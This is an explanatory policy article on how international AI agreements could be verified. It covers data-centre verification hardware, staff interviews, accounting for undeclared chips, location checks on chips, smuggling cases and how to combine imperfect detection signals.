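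Operators have good reason to fear these checks, because repeating a training run requires the model's weights, code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin School report, proposes that operators install verification hardware with a narrow purpose in their data centres. The governments would also set up a separate data centre, which both had examined, to run the agreed checks without revealing the private data.

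Cankaya proposes keeping the data in the operator's building. Taps would send hashes to the verifier, and the operator would bring the data matching a random sample of those hashes into an isolated room. Each side would have its own computer there, and both computers would receive the same data, repeat the job and check whether it was allowed. A result would leave the room only if the two computers agreed, and it would normally contain little more than the hashes that had passed.

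Under this design, glass splitters in the fibre-optic cables would give each side a copy of what the other sent, so neither would have to trust the other's computer. Nobody has built the design yet, but Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He also wants engineers to be able to install it within weeks or months, using parts already on the market.

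Some information would still get out. Even a message that a check had failed reveals a little, so Cankaya suggests limiting how many failures the two sides accept before they investigate. Operators would also have to keep data for as long as a verifier might ask for it, which could mean storing customers' conversations they would otherwise delete. The arrangement also depends on guards and inspectors, and a foreign government might recruit any of them.

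Sensors could also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover parts of AI models and even users' text. A slow meter on the main supply probably reveals much less than a fast probe on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier might protect secrets by recording fewer readings.

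Cankaya also raises a diplomatic problem. A hash that fails to match could mean cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse, but dismissing mismatches as faults would give cheats a ready excuse. He recommends that governments agree in advance how an investigation would proceed and how much more the operator would have to reveal at each stage.

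### Asking the staff

A verifier may be able to learn what a data centre is computing from the people who work there, without any special equipment. Interviewers could question engineers separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers, and a whistleblower programme would let staff report violations to the verifier in confidence. Both methods could help check compliance with almost any rule, including rules on code and data.

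Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowing to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. For example, if a secret training run involved 200 people, and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A government could also choose people who were unlikely to talk, so the true figures might be much lower. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

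### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. Once fully developed, each should be able to verify compliance on its own, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system. The table shows their assessment from July 2025.

| Layer | What it needs | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Secure chips, which may mean replacing existing ones | A log of what each chip did | Some versions are common, but not secure enough |
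| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted | Whether traffic fits the declared job | Needs development |
| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Sensors and a trusted cluster for analysis | Whether declared jobs are accurate and add up | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe channels and protection for staff | Any violation that staff know about | Ready to set up |
| Staff interviews | Access to staff | Inconsistencies in their accounts | Simple, with precedents |
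| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Potentially any violation | In use, but hard for others to verify |

The three technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers had made substantial progress. Some of that progress came in 2026, when Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson tested sensors on real chips and Anthropic proved the output of a large model. None of these experiments monitored a working AI data centre. The field is still small. A workshop in May on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

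The Oxford report estimates that governments need a few years of serious effort. This estimate assumes that developers can train large models across many sites and that agreements would have to cover secret military work, so a narrower agreement might be possible sooner. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that no technology exists that could confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

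Governments that could not wait for the missing technology might give inspectors greater access instead. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often take the technology's place, though a government that won't share its code with a rival's computer probably won't share it with the rival's inspectors either. If the available methods cannot show that chips are doing only permitted work, MIRI's draft treaty requires the operator to switch them off, which inspectors can verify with a power meter.

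## How much computing power could go undeclared

Inspectors can use meters, re-runs and interviews to check what a data centre is computing only if they know it exists. A state could follow the rules at every declared site and train a banned model at an undeclared one. A monitor can estimate how much compute might be at undeclared sites by subtracting the chips it can account for from the total that factories have made.

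### The balance of chips

The calculation works best in H100e:

- Unlocated chips = chips made − chips retired − chips found at known sites

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. That leaves an estimated 54 per cent at sites outside the database, with a 90 per cent interval of 21 to 70 per cent.

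The sites in the database had 15.7 GW of IT power at the end of November. The five largest averaged about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. Assuming an average of 1,000 across the whole database, its sites have roughly 15.7 million H100e. If that is 46 per cent of the total, the world has about 34 million H100e in operation, and about 18 million of them are outside the database. Across Epoch AI's interval, the number outside ranges from 4 million to 37 million.

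Most of these chips are probably uncatalogued rather than hidden. Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, gives priority to the largest sites, and often misses those below 100 MW. Many chips also belong to companies less prominent than the famous AI laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A bank with a few hundred chips in a rented hall, for example, has no reason to announce them, and researchers have little reason to look for them.

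Some chips that have been sold are not yet at any data centre. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that 4 million of these were not yet running. The gap comes from its assumption that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. A monitor who did not allow for this delay would treat a fifth of that total as missing.

Retired chips are harder to count, since an owner can scrap or resell old hardware without telling anyone. If a government reported that 5 per cent of its 2 million chips had failed, but half of those still worked, it would have 50,000 usable chips that were no longer counted. MIRI's draft treaty keeps broken chips on the register for this reason.

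Subtracting one very large number from another also magnifies small errors. If the world has 34 million H100e, a 1 per cent error in the total is 340,000 H100e, nearly three times the compute of a 100 MW site full of Nvidia's GB200 racks. Even with records accurate to 1 per cent, a monitor could rule out a hidden stock of millions of chips but not one of 100,000.

### How company records would narrow the gap

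The number of chips made is itself an estimate. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to help divide its revenue among products, then divides by price to estimate the number of chips. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing hardware was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That would be 3.4 million chips at an average of $30,000 each, or 3.1 million at $33,000, so a 10 per cent error in the price changes the count by about 300,000.

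Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, so researchers can infer less from revenue about how many they have and must rely more on company statements and press reports.

Chip makers' records would replace these estimates with counts. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, including smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq. Foreign inspectors could check samples, which would reveal fewer customers and prices than handing over every record. MIRI expects that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

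Customs records help investigators track chips that cross borders. Suppose Nvidia's books show 20,000 chips going to distributors in Malaysia, Malaysian customs record 6,000 leaving, and Malaysian owners report having 11,000. The remaining 3,000 may be in a warehouse, in an office whose owner forgot to report them, or in another country after being shipped under a false label. Investigators cannot tell from the records where the chips are, but they can identify which distributors to question.

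Memory makers could provide a separate check on the chip makers. If a chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and factories have delivered 8 million stacks, nobody can have made more than a million of those chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking the suppliers of data-centre equipment, because a hidden site needs many specialised parts besides chips. For new chips, they propose checking a random sample at intervals from the factory to destruction. Chips already in use are harder to track, but Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of them retrospectively.

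Estimates of undeclared computing power are most reliable when they draw on records the suspected state doesn't control. American and Taiwanese companies can say how many Nvidia chips left the factory, but Huawei's sales records are in China, and the Chinese government could order the company to change them. Outsiders would have to estimate Huawei's production from imported machines and materials, with a much wider margin of error.

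### How small a cluster matters

A public tracker that finds most sites above 100 MW would be a good start for an agreement covering only the largest training runs. MIRI's draft sets a much lower threshold, 16 H100e, which two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would just reach. Together, the servers draw about 20 kW, one five-thousandth of 100 MW.

The draft also measures an H100e by 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. The two measures give the same result for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. They differ for other chips, so negotiators would have to choose one before they could compare a register with Epoch AI's figures.

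Whether small clusters matter depends on how long they would take to break the rules:

- Time = size of the training run ÷ (H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × utilisation)

MIRI assumes 50 per cent utilisation, which it calls realistic but optimistic. The table uses 35 per cent to allow for a less skilful operator. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP and training of new models to 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column of the table shows a looser limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

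| Cluster (H100e) | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 104 days | 2.9 years | 286 years |
| 1,000 | 40 hours | 17 days | 4.6 years |
| 10,000 | 4 hours | 40 hours | 5.5 months |
| 121,000 | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours | 14 days |

The lower the limit negotiators choose, the smaller the clusters a monitor has to find. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e is a serious problem, because it could exceed the limit in under three weeks and would need only about 1.5 MW if it used H100s. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same cluster would take more than four years, so a monitor could concentrate on sites at least ten times as large.

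The 16 H100e threshold helps enforce the limit on training new models more than the limit on further training of existing ones. A cluster just small enough to escape registration would need almost three years to train a new model with 10²⁴ FLOP, but only three and a half months to give an existing model 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. The draft forbids using unregistered clusters to train such models further, but nobody would monitor those clusters.

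MIRI rates how useful each detection method would be to foreign verifiers for clusters of different sizes. These ratings are judgements, not test results.

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Some use | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Tracking the supply chain | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
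| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some use |
| Watching the black market | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Satellite and electricity data are useful for roughly the same sites that public trackers already cover. Below about 1,000 H100e, a verifier would depend on paperwork and people. MIRI is unsure how easily verifiers could find clusters of 1,000 H100e, and expects those below 100 H100e to be hard to find.

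The treaty text allows only 120 days for the whole register, but an appendix expects governments to find the largest clusters on the first day, clusters of 100 H100e by day 100, and clusters of 16 H100e only in the second year. The slower schedule makes some sense, because a cluster of 16 would need about that long to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Most AI chips are in a few very large clusters, so governments could also register most of the world's compute long before finding most of the clusters.

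### Better algorithms and training across several sites

A threshold that is safe today may not be safe in three years. MIRI uses a 2024 study's estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continues, the smallest cluster covered by the rule would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years, and less than one after three. The rule would then start to cover powerful personal computers. MIRI thinks monitoring those would be wrong and is unsure whether it would be possible.

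Progress also comes in jumps. The same study estimated that one invention, the transformer design used in modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A monitor could plan for a steady decline in the computation required, but a jump might make thousands of unregistered clusters dangerous before anyone lowered the threshold.

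By 2025 developers could train capable models with relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI described models of this size as close to the state of the art in August 2025, yet each took at most about a hundredth of the computation used for Grok 4. At 35 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100e could train DeepSeek-V3 in 50 days and gpt-oss-120B in 84. These totals exclude the experiments through which the developers learned to train models with so little compute, so a newcomer would need more.

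Newer models can also gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question, instead of during training. MIRI sees this as an early sign that training compute may become a poorer guide to danger. If so, an agreement that counted only training compute would not cover part of what large hidden clusters could do.

Splitting a training run among several sites would weaken a threshold in a different way. A hundred clusters of 16 H100e would have 1,600 H100e in total. If they could be linked without losing any speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days, or three weeks at half the speed. To prevent this, MIRI's draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. An inspector who found one small cluster would still have to discover that it was part of a larger one.

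The evidence that developers can spread training over many smaller clusters at scale is mixed. In 2025, Baker and colleagues cited growing success with this method as a reason why searching for suspicious buildings may not be enough. But companies have kept building single sites of a gigawatt or more, and Epoch AI expected one-site training to remain normal until about the end of 2027. Very small clusters also have too little memory to train the largest models (sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes in total), so a state would more plausibly use a few dozen medium-sized sites than thousands of tiny ones.

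Supply records and whistleblowers would still help detect a training run if a state split it across many sites. The run would need just as many chips at 30 sites as at one, and more people to install and maintain them.

### Checking where a chip is

Chips that report their own location could reduce the amount of computing power whose location is unknown. Satellite-navigation receivers need a clear signal, which they may not get inside a data centre, and researchers have built equipment that fakes the signal for about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends timing messages to and from the chip instead.

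This is the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which the delay before a chip's signed answer sets an upper limit on its distance from the server:

- Distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre, so a verifier who was sure the message went by cable could reduce the limit to 1,000 km. Using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

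An owner can delay a chip's reply, but no reply can travel faster than light. If the verifier uses that strict limit, delay only enlarges the area where the chip could be, so a dishonest owner could not use it to prove that a distant chip was nearby. Many verification systems use a looser method and estimate distance from typical internet speeds. IAPS cites an experiment in which deliberate delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and went undetected 74 per cent of the time. A fast private connection could also produce a false location in a system calibrated for ordinary internet traffic.

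The strict limit can make honest owners fail the check, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. Detours and congestion can make a nearby chip look far away. After trying the method on real internet timings, IAPS thought it might fail to verify the location of more than half of the chips whose owners had declared them honestly. More servers close to the chips would help. With very good coverage, the best recent methods place a machine within 10 km about half the time.

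IAPS estimated that a software system to detect chip smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system would be much more useful for that than for finding a state's secret data centre. A check that places a chip within a circle of 1,500 km radius can help to establish that the chip has not left the region. But the circle covers 7 million square kilometres, about three quarters of the area of China, so the check cannot show whether the chip is in the declared building or in an undeclared one in the next province.

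A chip that responds slowly could be on either side of a nearby border. For example, it could be in Kaliningrad, in Russia, or in Gdansk, in Poland, which are only about 100 km apart. IAPS suggests treating any chip that takes too long to respond as unverified, so that its owner has to prove its location in some other way.

Someone hiding a chip can keep it from responding to checks. If a register lists the chip, investigators can still use the missing response. For example, they can ask why 2,000 chips from the same buyer stopped responding in the same week. Missing responses give them no information about chips that were never enrolled in the system.

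### Location laws and Nvidia's software

No country yet appears to require proof of where AI chips are located, but the United States may soon require it for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, though it had not by 5 December.

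The act would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. Companies could use timing signals, inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. A sworn statement adds little if the monitor already doubts the company's word. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found in September that they were also the cheapest.

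Chip makers have argued that the technology isn't ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

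Nvidia's later actions suggest that he was at least partly right. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects data from servers and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers can then show American export officials which chips they have and where. On Nvidia's two newest families of chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delays to assess location.

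Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will check locations during an audit. It also plans to visit customers after delivery but has announced no penalties for those who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers a little over 100,000 GPUs so far. If all were Blackwell chips, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, less than 2 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

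An international agreement could build on such a system, but China would have little reason to trust it, because an American company runs the service and American officials use the results. The Chip Security Act also applies only to exports, so China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States. A treaty body would need its own servers and access to every member's chips.

Location checks do not stop anyone from using a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to confirm its licence before going online. Baker and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive fresh permission. A hidden cluster would soon become nearly useless, so this method could limit undeclared compute as well as find it. However, whoever issued the permissions could switch off another country's data centres, and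 the method would fail if engineers found a way round the chip's security.

### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022 and has spent four years looking for hardware that its owners want to hide, with discouraging results. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The upper figure is ten times the lower one, even though American companies designed the chips and American investigators have access to the companies' sales records.

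Chips usually disappear after a legal sale. The researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports them lawfully, relabels them, sends them on to China and then vanishes. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, though smuggled chips may well cost more.

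In November 2025 American prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals accused of sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and the following March they charged three people over a scheme that allegedly involved billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and the best-known defendant of 2026, has pleaded not guilty, according to *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Investigators are also looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, over allegations described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Megaspeed says it obeys export rules.

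Even a small share of the world's chips can matter to a treaty that limits training runs. At 35 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s in one place would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in four hours, although they are only about 0.3 per cent of the world total of 34 million H100e. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion, tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be correct as a share of the world's chips, but the known cases are little guide to how many investigators have missed.

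Governments may be able to find chips that were smuggled into their countries. If China joined an agreement, it could find and declare many of the smuggled chips there. It might hesitate, because a list of serial numbers would help American prosecutors identify the sellers. Negotiators could address this by promising not to use the register in smuggling cases, though some smugglers would then go free.

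Rewarding whistleblowers might expose more cases. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay them between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Its sponsor's office said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. The bill still needed House approval.

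### Chips rented abroad

A company can also use chips remotely while they stay where their owner says they are. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best American ones, a White House official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government rejected the allegation and Moonshot did not respond to it, according to The Straits Times. If the official was right about the remote access, a location check would have shown only that the chips were in Thailand.

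The Commerce Department's rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from clusters abroad that could train advanced models. Data-centre operators in Malaysia and Singapore are among those affected. Another measure attached to the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write restrictions on remote use by Chinese AI companies into law. Officials need to know who the customers are to enforce either measure, and that information is often missing even for sites whose locations are publicly known.

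Rental would matter less under an agreement that most countries had joined, because the chips would be on Malaysia's register and inspectors could check the work there whoever had ordered it. But companies from member countries could still rent uninspected chips in countries that had not joined. A customer could also divide a large job among several rental companies, each of which would see only a small, permitted part. To detect this, monitors would have to add up computing by customer as well as by building, but a customer can use several company names.

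### Combining imperfect signals

Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open sources among 15 supplementary mechanisms. These are methods that could not complete any of the main checks, or that a cheat could clearly get round even when inspectors used them well. A state could place a data centre where satellites would not recognise it, and a careful state would not release any information publicly. For their main methods, the researchers could at least outline a plausible defence against every trick they had thought of.

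They still want monitors to use the weaker methods, because a state that evades one may expose itself to another. Very few companies know how to build data centres underwater, for example, so a state that hired one to hide a site from satellites would add people who could reveal it. Concealing a site on land would probably also cost more and involve more people than building it openly.

Combining independent detection methods makes a hidden site more likely to be exposed. If, for example, supply records have a 40 per cent chance of exposing it, satellite images 30 per cent, and whistleblowers 20 per cent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. The site therefore has about a 66 per cent chance of being exposed by at least one of them, compared with 40 per cent for the best single method.

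But one good plan for hiding a site can defeat several methods at once. Suppose half of all cheating states are skilful enough to escape all three signals, and each signal is twice as likely as before to expose the other half, at 80, 60 and 40 per cent. The average for each signal is unchanged, but the chance that at least one exposes the site is now only 48 per cent, not much better than supply records alone. A monitor who assumed the signals were independent would overestimate the chance of detection, most of all for the states with the best-hidden sites.

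The same caution applies to repeated searches, because a site that escapes the first search may have escaped for a reason that still applies in later ones. A monitor with a 20 per cent chance of finding a site each year would have a 67 per cent chance over five years if the years were independent, but a lower chance if the same reason kept the site hidden from one year to the next.

Whistleblowers are a promising way to detect undeclared computing today partly because frontier models need so many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors credited by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project may need fewer people, which could lower the chance that someone reports it, although people will still have to build the site and repair the machines.

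Adding more signals also produces more false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that resemble data centres in some way but are not, and each of the three signals wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If a single signal were enough to justify a visit, inspectors would have about 300 of these buildings to check. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so checking them all would take about 15 years.

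Inspectors could wait until two signals agreed. If false alarms were independent, that would leave only about three wrongly flagged buildings, but it would cut the chance of finding the real site from 66 to 21 per cent. False alarms can, however, have a common cause. A bitcoin mine buys transformers and cooling equipment and can look like an AI data centre from above, so supply records and satellite images might both flag it even if it contained no AI chips.
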